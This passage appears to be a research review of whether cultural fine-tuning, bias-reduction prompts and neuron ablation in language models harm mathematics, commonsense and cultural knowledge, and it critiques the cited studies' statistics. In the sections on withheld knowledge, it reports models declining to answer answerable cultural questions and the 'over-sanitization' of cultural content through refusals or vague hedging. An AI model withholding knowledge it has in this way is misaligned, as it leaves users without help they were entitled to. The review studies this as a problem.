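Sahu and colleagues translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages to make MDolci, a dataset of 3.1 million examples. About 15% of the examples (474,800) had a cultural label. In their first training experiment, they fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a finished multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the culturally labeled examples.

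In the second experiment, the researchers kept all the data and added written markers for each example's cultural category, location, subject and task. They trained one model on the original MDolci and another on the marked version, both starting from the base version of Tiny Aya. The markers came between the prompt and the answer, so the second model learned to label each question before answering it. They randomly removed many of the markers during training so that the model would learn to supply them itself.

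| Model | NormAd | BLEnD | MGSM | Global MMLU | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 70.8 | 32.8 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 67.0 |
| Change after training on the cultural 15% | +0.2 | −0.8 | −5.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Tiny Aya Base trained on all of MDolci | 65.4 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 41.3 |
| Change when the data also had markers | +8.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +2.3 | +6.0 |

NormAd and BLEnD test cultural knowledge, BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and Global MMLU contains academic questions in many languages. MGSM is the mathematics test from the previous section.

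After training on the cultural 15%, the model lost five points in mathematics and barely improved on either cultural test. The mathematics score fell in all 11 languages, by less than half a point in Russian and by nine points in Japanese. The academic score changed less consistently, dropping by almost six points in English but rising by four in Swahili. A version trained only on the English cultural examples did worse, losing seven points in mathematics and three on Global MMLU, though it also went through its smaller dataset six times instead of twice.

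The experiment doesn't establish that cultural knowledge displaced mathematical ability. The cultural examples probably contained little mathematics, and MDolci itself may also have caused the drop. Tiny Aya Global had already been trained on a larger and better-optimised mix of data. After further training on part of MDolci, its mathematics score fell to 55.1, exactly the score that the base model reached when trained on all of MDolci. The match may be a coincidence, since the two models started from different places, but it suggests that further training on any part of MDolci might have lowered the score. Training on a random 15% of the dataset would have tested this.

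The markers look much better, and the developer doesn't have to discard any data. But their gain of eight points on NormAd comes from a multilingual version of the test in which the model answers directly. When the model reasoned step by step first, the markers lowered the score from 68.6 to 64.7 in the same languages and from 70.6 to 66.9 in English. The mathematics average was unchanged, but scores in individual languages shifted widely, including a gain of nine points in Chinese and a loss of 12 in Spanish. The markers also named each example's subject and task, so the cultural labels may not account for all of the improvement.

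Neither experiment tested general commonsense. They show that a poor choice of cultural data can go along with a loss in mathematics, which matters to developers, but a model could get worse at arithmetic and still correctly answer commonsense questions, such as whether water can freeze.

### Indian models compared with the models they came from

The other prominent report of loss concerns models that companies and researchers have already built for Indian users. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models with the general models they came from. It used the CulturalBench questions on India and the United States, and repeated each one 120 times with the answer options in different orders.

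| General model → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta's score on India improved, and by just three points. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that regional training "displaces general knowledge without reliably adding localized knowledge". The claim about localized knowledge seems right for these four models. Their developers trained them mainly on text in Indian languages, but learning Hindi evidently doesn't bring much knowledge of Indian customs.

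The first half of the claim is poorly supported. Knowing American customs is cultural knowledge about another place, not general knowledge that people everywhere share. There were also only 20 questions about the United States, so each is worth five points, and Aryabhatta's eight-point drop is fewer than two questions. Asking them 120 times evens out the effect of option order but doesn't make the 20 questions more representative.

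Three of the four models also got worse on the questions about India, which is odd if local knowledge was displacing foreign knowledge. More general damage would fit better. Agarwal and colleagues counted invalid responses as wrong, so a model that had become worse at following instructions would lose points on both countries. Gajendra and Airavata started from the same Llama model, yet one lost ten points on the American questions and the other gained one, so differences in how they were then trained must explain the gap.

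### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested different things. Feng and colleagues found no loss on two commonsense tests, while Sahu and colleagues found losses in mathematics and academic knowledge. Both results could hold for the same model. The training recipes also differed in several ways that affect forgetting.

| | *CulFiT* | Nyandwi and colleagues' image model | Tiny Aya on cultural data |
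|---|---|---|---|
| Size of starting model | 7 and 8 billion parameters | 7 billion | 3.35 billion |
| Cultural examples available | About 62,000 | 18 million | 474,800 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.000025 |
| General data mixed in | None reported | 5.8 million examples | None reported |
| Largest reported general loss | None | None | 5.0 points in mathematics |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Sahu and colleagues used a peak rate two and a half times that of Feng and colleagues and five times that of Nyandwi and colleagues, on a smaller model and with no other data mixed in to protect older skills. Feng and colleagues also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A loss of older skills is therefore least surprising with Sahu and colleagues' Tiny Aya recipe, whatever the topic of the data.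 The choice of which weights to train can also matter, as the Gemma experiment in the opening section showed.

The damage doesn't simply grow with the amount of training data. The image model trained on by far the most cultural examples and held up well, no doubt helped by the general data in its mix. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that their GPT-3.5 models got worse even at the cultural tasks once the training set grew beyond 500 generated examples. They suspect overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its examples so closely that it does worse on anything new. All of those examples were rewordings of the same 50 questions, so generating more added little new content.

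The results also depend on the starting model. Counting CulturalBench and the exam questions, Llama gained more than Qwen from the same *CulFiT* recipe on five of the six scores where their gains could differ by more than rounding, and it had started lower on nearly all of them. A model that follows instructions poorly can improve easily by training on any tidy dataset, while further training can do more damage to a model its developers have already tuned carefully, such as Tiny Aya Global.

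Scores can also vary by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned recent open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times and changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same Greek benchmark. This 7.7-point range is larger than any average change in general scores that Feng and colleagues or Sahu and colleagues report.

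In the low-scoring run, the model failed to put its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. A plain multiple-choice commonsense test may give steadier scores. Even so, Sahu and colleagues report single runs, so it is unknown how much of the five-point loss in mathematics would reappear with another seed. A later section covers how to test statistically for "no loss".

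Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found that most of the accuracy loss came from the half of their data that contained only direct answers, rather than the half that contained worked reasoning. If cultural and non-cultural examples differed in the same way, the result could easily be mistaken for an effect of culture.

Training on cultural data can also weaken parts of cultural ability itself, which a developer who checked only CommonsenseQA would miss. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that cultural fine-tuning brought models' answers closer to those of real populations but sharply reduced the variety in their behaviour across cultures. Arif and colleagues trained their three models to resist false statements about a country's norms. The share of answers that fitted the true norm despite a false statement rose from 43% or less to between 85 and 93%, but the models did slightly worse when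 the prompt stated a true norm.

### Replaying old data

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing earlier training data, or something like it, into the new data. Nyandwi and colleagues drew about a quarter of their training data, 5.8 million general examples, from the instruction data of the model they started from. Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept 5,211 English examples in their Greek data for the same reason, and their models' general ability stayed within a few points of where it began.

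Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied why replay works and when it fails. They train the model to reduce two errors at once:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed data

The number λ sets how strongly training protects the old behaviour. For the second term, they got the best results by measuring how far the model's predictions had drifted from those of the original model. For each position in a replayed text, this drift is

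Σ p_old(w) × log(p_old(w) / p_new(w))

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and the current model give it. The drift, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree completely. Training with this term leaves the model free to change its predictions about new material as long as it keeps its old predictions about old material.

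Developers often lack the original training data because few companies publish it. Marek and colleagues found that a model can generate a substitute. Given only the marker that opens a text, Llama 3.2 1B produced passages that resembled its pre-training data, such as the start of a medical paper, a retelling of Cinderella or a piece of computer code. Replaying these passages worked about as well as replaying outside data.

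In their most realistic test, they trained this Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, on about 200,000 examples. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on CommonsenseQA and two tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average. Replay with the drift term prevented almost all of the loss, and the model still learned Verilog.

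In this experiment, training on chip design lowered a score that includes everyday commonsense, although the two are clearly different abilities. This is ordinary forgetting, and a drop in commonsense after training on wedding customs could also be ordinary forgetting. If the drop disappears when the developer adds replay, cultural knowledge and commonsense aren't entangled in the sense that matters here, because the developer has changed the model's cultural knowledge while preserving its commonsense.

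Marek and colleagues also tried replaying the public training data of a different model, OLMo 3, with the ordinary objective of predicting the next token. This caused more forgetting than no replay at all, possibly because the model now had a second unfamiliar body of text to learn. The same data worked well with the drift term. Developers who mix in whatever general dataset is available may therefore not prevent much forgetting.

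LoRA does not always reduce forgetting either. When Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more, although many developers assume that it forgets less because it trains fewer weights. The good results for *CulFiT* probably owe more to its data and its modest learning rate than to LoRA. Low learning rates did reduce forgetting in Marek and colleagues' small models, but the models then took many more steps to reach the same level on the new material. With replay, the models forgot little even at a high learning rate.

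Even with replay, a small model trained on a lot of text may forget old material as it learns new material because it has little capacity left. This loss could be mistaken for entanglement. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on English and some Spanish until it had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter. When they then taught it more Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English, even with replay. A model of the same size that had seen just 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English.

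Open models of the kind that regional developers use lie between these extremes. Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,800 tokens per parameter, according to the 35-model Japanese study. It is uncertain how close that brings it to capacity, since the saturated models in the experiments were more than a thousand times smaller. But if cultural training lowers a small model's commonsense despite good replay, limited capacity is one possible reason. Repeating the experiment with a larger model from the same family would help test this, because a loss caused by limited capacity should shrink as the model grows, while a loss caused by shared mechanisms has no obvious reason to.

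## Effects of bias reduction on cultural knowledge, and of one culture's training on others

If cultural knowledge is separate from a model's other abilities, it should stay the same when developers change something else. But cultural scores fell after training on English comprehension. Bias reduction is a harder test because it deals with age, sex, rank and religion, which many customs also concern. A model that learns not to judge people by their sex may also stop using what it knows about how a society treats men and women.

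Researchers often report a single score for cultural knowledge, which makes sense only if models that know more about Jordanian weddings also know more about Japanese business etiquette. If they don't, cultural knowledge may be separate from general commonsense for one country or topic but not for another. Experiments that train a model on one culture and test it on others can help show whether knowledge of different cultures is linked.

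### Stereotypes and customs in the same question

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, built SOBACO, a Japanese test that measures social bias and cultural commonsense in one format. (The same team ran the neuron experiments in the opening section.) Its questions come in pairs that differ only in the middle sentence. Both questions in a pair have the same opening sentence, final question and three possible answers, which are two surnames and an option for "can't be determined". In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a man and a woman in a relationship, and the model must identify which is female.

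- In the bias version, Suzuki has lashed out violently at Sato. A stereotype suggests that Sato is the woman, but nothing in the text settles it, so the right answer is that it can't be determined.
- In the cultural version, Sato celebrated Shichi-go-san at the ages of three and seven. This festival is for girls of three and seven and boys of five, so the right answer is Sato.

Both versions prompt the model to infer a person's sex from one detail. A model told to avoid stereotypes has to distinguish the first inference, which is unfair, from the second, which is ordinary local knowledge. If it simply avoids inferring anyone's sex, it will choose "can't be determined" both times, and its bias score will improve while its cultural score falls. Other pairs deal with age and rank. For example, if Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters a meeting room, Sato is probably the senior of the two.

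The researchers wrote 66 templates of each kind and varied the names, wording and order of answers to make 5,976 questions of each kind. They tested ten models: eight versions of Llama 3.1 and its Japanese offshoot Swallow, with 8 or 70 billion parameters; GPT-4o-mini; and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers. They then tried four prompts meant to reduce bias:

- a warning not to give a biased answer
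- a request for a reason in favour of each option, with no mention of bias
- a request to pick out the stereotyped option and explain why it is biased, followed by the question again
- a request to answer the question a second time while avoiding stereotypes.

When a prompt lowered the bias score, cultural accuracy also tended to fall, by as much as 75% of its original value. The last two prompts reduced bias the most and also lowered cultural accuracy the most. Across all 40 combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation between the change in bias and the change in cultural accuracy was 0.61. For JCommonsenseQA, the Japanese test of everyday commonsense, the correlation was only 0.03, and scores mostly changed very little.

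This apparent separation between cultural and general commonsense could come from differences between the tests. JCommonsenseQA has no "can't be determined" option, so it couldn't show whether a model had become more likely to decline to answer. It is also much easier. With a plain prompt, the models scored 74–95% on it and 37–67% on the cultural questions. A fair comparison would need general commonsense questions of similar difficulty that also let the model decline to answer.

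### Lost or withheld?

A model has lost knowledge if no reasonable prompt brings it back, and is withholding it if it could give the right answer but does something else. A warning in the prompt can't cause permanent loss because it doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it restores the old behaviour. The warning could still confuse the model while it is there, which would look different from declining to answer.

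Yamamoto and colleagues counted how often each model chose "can't be determined", which is the right answer to only about 2% of the cultural questions. The table gives these rates with the plain prompt and after the request to answer again without stereotypes. The third column is an estimate of how often the model was right when it named someone: its accuracy divided by the share of answers that gave a name.

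| Model | Correct, plain prompt | Correct when it named someone | "Can't be determined", plain prompt | "Can't be determined", second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 53% | about 70% | 25% | 84% |
| Swallow 70B, instruction-tuned | 51% | about 67% | 24% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 70B | 67% | about 80% | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | about 41% | 7% | 46% |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 40% | about 48% | 19% | 40% |

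After the request, Llama 70B named someone in 16% of its answers. Even if all of those were right, its accuracy would be about 18%, down from 53% before. It declined most of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

These two large models mostly withheld their knowledge of the customs, and Swallow 70B's results show this more clearly. After the same request, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 27% and named someone about 33% of the time. Under the plain prompt, its average probability had been close to its accuracy, so it was probably right in roughly three-quarters or more of the answers that named someone, up from two-thirds. It may have kept answering only the easier questions, but there is no sign that it started to mix up the customs.

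GPT-4o-mini and the small Llama model had little knowledge to withhold. When they named someone, they were right no more often than if they had picked one of the two names at random, at least when they had to answer without reasoning first. DeepSeek, which could reason, was the most accurate and the least affected by the request. That fits the idea that reasoning helps a model tell a custom from a stereotype, though one model is weak evidence.

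The test also encourages caution. In two of its three wordings, even the plain prompt tells the model to name someone only if the background information alone settles the question. A deep bow is good evidence of rank but not proof, so a strict reader could defend the answer "can't be determined".

Fine-tuning is different because it changes the weights. Yamamoto and colleagues trained Swallow 70B on 7,410 questions about disability, nationality, appearance and religion from BBQ, the test of stereotypes. Its bias score on SOBACO fell, and so did its cultural accuracy, although the training had not covered age, sex or rank. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports similar spillover across ten models, with methods aimed at one kind of bias often changing others. It is less clear whether Swallow lost any knowledge. Many BBQ questions have "not enough information" as the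 right answer, so the model may just have learned to choose that option more often. Asking it the cultural questions again with only the two names as options would help distinguish these explanations.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found a similar pattern outside Japan. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require treating groups differently to answer correctly. For example, an American synagogue is allowed to restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. Four common anti-bias prompts lowered three large models' scores on such questions in nearly every case. Some models reversed correct statements of fact. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, when prompted to be fair, that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to also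 treat groups differently where they shouldn't.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, make the strongest case that models have this knowledge but often don't use it. They gave some of the same questions to ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked each model to decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment before answering. On questions that call for different treatment, this method gave the best scores in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. They conclude that models have the ability but default to equal treatment because it is simpler.

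Some of their other results suggest that the two-step prompt replaced one blanket tendency with another. Half the questions called for different treatment, but Llama 3 8B put at least 98.9% of all questions in that group on every test. Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, put almost none of the questions about cultural appropriation there, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. On two of the four tests, giving the models the opposite of the correct labels hardly changed their final answers. The prompt clearly changes models' answers, but it is less clear that it helps them recognise when a difference matters.

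For developers, withheld knowledge is a milder problem than lost knowledge because it doesn't call for more cultural training, but it is still a problem for users. *AlignCultura* (2026) found that open models were especially prone to "over-sanitization", its term for refusals or vague hedging that suppress cultural content. A user who asks how to greet a senior colleague in Osaka and gets a paragraph on avoiding generalisations is no better off than if the model lacked the knowledge.

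### Twelve examples from one country

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam et al., 2025) tests whether a model that learns about one Arab country gets better at reasoning about others. Arab countries share a language but differ in food, festivals and family customs. The study uses about 3,200 statements from 13 countries, each with one right and two wrong endings. One Algerian item is about a dessert that a mother likes to make as a good omen on happy occasions, and the options are date cookies, beverages and khfaf, a kind of fried dough.

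Each model received 12 examples from a single country, one for each topic, such as weddings, parenting and food. The examples were either put in the prompt or used for training with DITTO, a method that trains a model to prefer human-written examples to its own attempts. Each model was then tested on multiple choice, where it picks an option by its letter, and on completion, where it scores a point if it gives the right ending the highest probability as a continuation of the statement. The table shows the starting scores and the average change over the 13 source countries.

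| Model | Multiple choice: start | DITTO | Examples in prompt | Completion: start | DITTO | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.7 | +17.6 | +17.7 | 32.9 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34.6 | +22.8 | +3.6 | 32.5 | +0.7 | +3.2 |
| ALLaM 7B | 69.9 | +0.1 | −14.9 | 36.4 | −1.3 | +3.5 |
| SILMA 9B | 70.8 | +1.1 | +0.5 | 32.4 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

Almheiri and colleagues summarise this as an average gain of 10% in other countries for the two multilingual models, Qwen and Gemma. Almost all of the gain came from multiple choice, where the two models improved by about 15 points on average, compared with under 2 points in completion. ALLaM and SILMA, which were built for Arabic, gained little on multiple choice, and examples in the prompt made ALLaM much worse.

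The models may have learned something that Arab cultures have in common, or got better at reasoning from a local point of view. If so, cultural knowledge would be a shared ability, and a developer could improve it for a small country by training on data from a large one. The models may instead have learned how to do the task. They may already have known many of the answers and needed a few examples to see what kind of answer the test required.

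The second reading fits most of the results better. Twelve examples from Indonesia or the United States helped Qwen about as much as twelve Arab ones. With the examples in the prompt, Qwen averaged 69% after Arab, American or Acehnese examples and 71% after examples from Papua (Aceh and Papua are Indonesian provinces). Almheiri and colleagues point out that seven of the 12 American examples didn't conflict with Arab values or weren't specific to the United States. But even compatible examples contain no information about particular Arab customs, such as what an Algerian mother bakes.

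The starting scores support the same conclusion. Gemma began at 35% on multiple choice, where guessing among three options gives 33%. A capable multilingual model that scores this close to chance may well be failing at the format. Qwen rose to 69% with DITTO, about where the two Arabic models had started. It scored 71% with 100 examples instead of 12, although on a slightly different set of test questions. A model learning new customs should keep improving as it sees more of them, so the small gain suggests that Qwen was learning the format, which takes few examples.

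The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify a statement's country from Qwen's internal state. Training Qwen on the Emirates improved its scores for all 13 countries, but made only Emirati statements easier to identify.

There is also some evidence for a shared ability. In the two multilingual models, multiple-choice gains with DITTO were somewhat larger between countries with similar customs, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.33. But the correlations were negative for the two Arabic models, and geographical distance barely predicted the gains. Gains were also larger for family relationships than for idioms. This could mean that family customs transfer better, but a model that learns the format will also gain most on the topics it already knows.

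Some gains between neighbouring countries may come from similar languages rather than shared culture. *MET* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on moral reasoning in one language at a time and tested it in six. Training in Korean improved results in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training in Hindi improved Korean by the same amount. Both languages put the verb last. Training in Chinese improved Korean by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean made Chinese slightly worse, although Korean culture has much more in common with Chinese culture than with Indian culture. These differences are small.

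Twelve ordinary questions in the same format, with no cultural content, would have been a useful control.

### Proverbs, poems and grammar

A later Arabic study did include a non-cultural control. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) tested whether learning about a culture helps a model understand that culture's proverbs and idioms, and vice versa. One would expect so, since a proverb usually makes more sense to someone who knows how its speakers live. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 800 to 1,000 examples of customs, proverbs or poetry. As the control, they trained the same models on 980 questions about Arabic language and grammar. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

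| Training data | Customs in six countries | Proverbs | Egyptian idioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs (ArabCulture) | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Customs (Palm) | +0.3 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
| Proverbs | −0.2 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Poetry | 0.0 | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Language and grammar | +2.4 | −0.8 | −2.4 |

Training on customs did not improve scores on the test of customs. Only training on grammar questions raised them in all four models. Attia and colleagues suggest that general competence in Arabic limited the models more than a lack of cultural knowledge did. If that is right, this cultural score partly reflects language ability. But the test has only 180 questions, so the 2.4-point gain amounts to about four questions and could be due to chance.

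The ArabCulture row is relevant to the two readings of the 13-country study because both experiments used the same collection of statements. Attia and colleagues removed the wrong endings and trained the models to produce the right ones. They used about 80 times as many examples but gave the models no practice in choosing between options, and the large gain disappeared. The models and the final test were partly different, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is what one would expect if the earlier gain came mostly from the format.

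Many individual answers changed even where the table shows zeros. After training on proverbs or poetry, the models' answers about customs changed from wrong to right 185 times and from right to wrong 189 times. Jordan gained a net 32 correct answers and Syria lost 18. Answers about food and traditional games improved, while those about clothing, history and religion got worse. Attia and colleagues suggest that this training favours knowledge from everyday life over historical facts.

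The counts are weak evidence. They add up results from four models, two kinds of training and three runs each, so a single question can count up to 24 times, and two Jordanian questions could account for the whole gain of 32. Of the 15 averages in the table, only the gain in idioms after training on poetry is statistically distinguishable from zero, and one such result in 15 could easily occur by chance.

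The differences between models are more reliable. Training on the Palm customs data lowered proverb scores by 3.7 points in ALLaM and 3.0 points in Fanar, another Arabic model, while the two multilingual models tended to improve. ALLaM and Fanar had started at about 90%, so their scores had further to fall. Averaging the results of all four models would make the training appear to have no effect.

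### When every country gets the same answer

Training on many cultures at once has a different drawback. *Aligned but Flattened* examines it with 31 questions from the World Values Survey, on topics such as trust, religion and politics. The researchers asked six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters to answer as real respondents, 80 from each of 14 countries, described by country, age, sex, class and education. Then they fine-tuned the models on the answers of 20 other respondents per country.

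They scored both accuracy and variety with one measure of similarity. For a question with k ordered options, the similarity of answers a and b is

1 − |a − b| / (k − 1)

For unordered options, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the real people it imitates. Diversity is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both scores range from 0 to 100.

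Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but also lowered diversity in every model, from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. The real respondents' diversity score was 37.9. Before training, the models used between two and three different options per question. Afterwards, most used little more than one, compared with 3.6 for the real respondents.

The alignment score itself rewards some of this. Suppose a question has three unordered answers, chosen by 50%, 30% and 20% of people. A model that always gives the most common answer matches a randomly chosen person 50% of the time, while a model that gives the three answers in their true proportions matches only 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The second model scores lower even though it represents the population more accurately.

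The models also always gave their single most probable answer, so even a model that had learned the proportions perfectly would give the majority answer every time. This can't be the whole explanation, since the untrained models also gave their most probable answer and varied more. The training also didn't always lead to the majority answer. When asked how much people trust those of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every person, although 54% of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat". The researchers see this as the models falling back on a safe middle option, but "trust somewhat" would have been safer, because an option chosen by more than half of people always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers.

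*Aligned but Flattened* offers a deeper explanation, based on matrix rank. A model's answers can be arranged in a table with a row for each country and a column for each question. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, so the rank is 1 if all the rows are multiples of a single row. Neural networks tend to learn low-rank solutions when simple ones are enough. The researchers propose that pre-training leaves only a narrow set of directions in which fine-tuning can change the model. In their account, fine-tuning uses these directions to learn the patterns that reduce its error fastest, which are those of the majority, and the finer differences between cultures are lost.

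As evidence, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and pooled them. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons active before fine-tuning were still in the pool afterwards, and there were usually fewer than half as many new neurons as old ones. But the number of active neurons is a rough stand-in for rank, and a model that gives everyone the same answer might show less varied activity for that reason alone. The researchers don't present this as a causal test.

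*CuMA* (2026) proposes a simpler cause. If Nigerian and Australian answers push the same weights in opposite directions, the updates partly cancel, and the model ends up with an average that suits neither country. Its remedy is to give groups separate sets of added weights, which *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) also recommends for different national cultures. But this conflict isn't always severe. *CoCoA* (2026) trained one set of added weights on ten cultural settings together and achieved about 91% of the reduction in cultural bias that ten separate sets did. Values may be harder to combine than facts, because a model can learn what both Algerians and Australians bake, but two countries' opinions on the same question compete for one answer.

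### Cultural knowledge as one thing

These experiments give little evidence that cultural knowledge is a single ability that grows or shrinks as a whole, since knowledge of facts about different places shows few signs of changing together. Readiness to commit to an answer, familiarity with the format and perhaps competence in the language did change scores across many cultures at once. None of these is specific to culture, and any of them could also change a general commonsense score.

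Cultural knowledge and general commonsense could be separate in a model even if their test scores change together, because every test measures both what the model knows and the habits it needs to express that knowledge. If both scores drop after regional alignment, that might mean only that the model has become more hesitant. The same hesitancy might lower the cultural score alone if only the cultural test lets the model decline to answer.

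Different cultural tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. The written markers that Sahu and colleagues added to their training data, for example, raised scores on NormAd but not on BLEnD. The researchers treat BLEnD as a test of cultural knowledge and NormAd as a test of cultural preferences, so averaging the two scores would hide the difference. Anyone claiming that cultural knowledge survived some change, or that commonsense survived cultural training, therefore has to specify which countries, topics and kind of answer the claim covers.

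## Switching off neurons and reading internal states

Researchers can try to separate what a model knows from how it tends to answer by switching off parts of the network to see which answers change, or by reading its internal state to check whether a piece of knowledge is there. Both approaches require access to the model's weights, so the results in this section all come from open models of about 1 to 35 billion parameters.

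### What a neuron is

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers. For every token in the text, the layers pass along a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer adds two things to it:

h_new = h_old + a + f

The term a comes from the attention modules, which bring in information from other tokens. The term f comes from the MLP module (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately and seems to supply much of the model's stored knowledge. In recent models, f is a weighted sum:

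f = Σ φ(g_k) × u_k × v_k

Here v_k is a fixed list of numbers learned in training, while g_k and u_k depend on the current token. The function φ is zero when its input is zero. In the main study below, a neuron is one of the numbers g_k (or a similar number in an attention module). Each g_k acts as a gate that controls how much of v_k enters the hidden state.

A researcher ablates a neuron by setting g_k to zero, which removes v_k from the sum. If the model then does worse on cultural questions, that neuron was helping to produce its answers. Gemma 3 12B has about 1.1 million such neurons, and switching them off one by one over thousands of questions would take far too long, so researchers need a faster way to guess which ones matter.

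### How CULNIG finds cultural neurons

Yamamoto and colleagues call their method CULNIG. It gives every neuron a score for each question:

score = n × ∂P/∂n

Here n is the neuron's value and P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The gradient, ∂P/∂n, is the rate at which P changes with n. If n is 2 and P rises by 0.03 per unit of n, the score is 0.06, so removing the neuron should lower P by about six percentage points.

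The score is a straight-line estimate, so it will be inaccurate if the true relationship curves between n and zero. It also scores each neuron separately, although the later ablation removes thousands together. But one run of the model on a question is enough to score all its neurons.

The full method has five steps.

1. Score all neurons on 12,701 multiple-choice items from BLEnD about food, work and sport. For each item, take the neuron's highest score at any token, and give more weight to items that the model answers correctly with confidence.
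2. Score them again with the question deleted, leaving only the answer options and the formatting instructions, and subtract the result. This lowers the rank of neurons that merely help the model read options or answer in the right format.
3. Keep the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons.
4. Discard those that also rank in the top 1% on a reading test whose answers are country names. In one item, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from one and works there, and the model must name the country he went to. This requires no knowledge of customs.
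5. Set the remaining neurons to zero and test the model on BLEnD items about education, family and holidays, and on other tests.

Without the filter in step 4, ablation lowered Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 100% to almost zero on the country-name test, whereas with it they still scored 96% and 100%. Without the filter in step 2, the method selected fewer neurons in Gemma 3 12B but damaged general commonsense more, lowering its CommonsenseQA score to 70% instead of 75%.

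This second result indicates that many of the neurons that contribute most to cultural answers also have general uses. CULNIG is designed to filter those neurons out, so it can find neurons that are mainly cultural, but it can't show that cultural answers depend on mainly cultural neurons alone.

### What six models lost

Yamamoto and colleagues ablated fewer than 1% of the neurons in each of six models, and BLEnD scores fell by 21 to 30 points. In every model except Gemma 3 27B, CommonsenseQA scores fell significantly further than they did when random neurons were ablated, although the researchers describe performance on general tests as "largely unaffected".

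Points on the two tests aren't directly comparable, because a model that only guesses gets 25% on BLEnD and 20% on CommonsenseQA. A better measure is the share of the score above chance that the model loses:

share lost = (score before − score after) / (score before − chance)

For example, Gemma 3 12B fell from 64.2% to 37.9% on BLEnD. It lost 26.3 of the 39.2 points it had above chance, or 67%. The table gives this share for each model.

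| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | CommonsenseQA, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59% | 21% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 38% | 11% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 74% | 44% | 7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 74% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| Falcon3 10B | 68% | 32% | 13% | 1% |

The two Gemma models lost most of their advantage over guessing on BLEnD but little of it on CommonsenseQA. Llama, by contrast, lost 44% of its advantage on CommonsenseQA, compared with 7% when the researchers switched off random neurons, so its commonsense was clearly affected. Its score on QNLI, a reading test with two possible answers, fell from 64% to 49%, about what guessing would give. Switching off random neurons also lowered that score, to 56%, so Llama may just be more fragile than the others.

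The BLEnD column probably exaggerates how specialised the neurons are, because Yamamoto and colleagues also used BLEnD to choose them, with different topics but the same format and source. CulturalBench is a fairer test. In Gemma 3 12B, the cultural loss exceeds the commonsense loss by 59 percentage points with BLEnD but only 23 with CulturalBench. The cultural loss is still larger in all six models on both tests.

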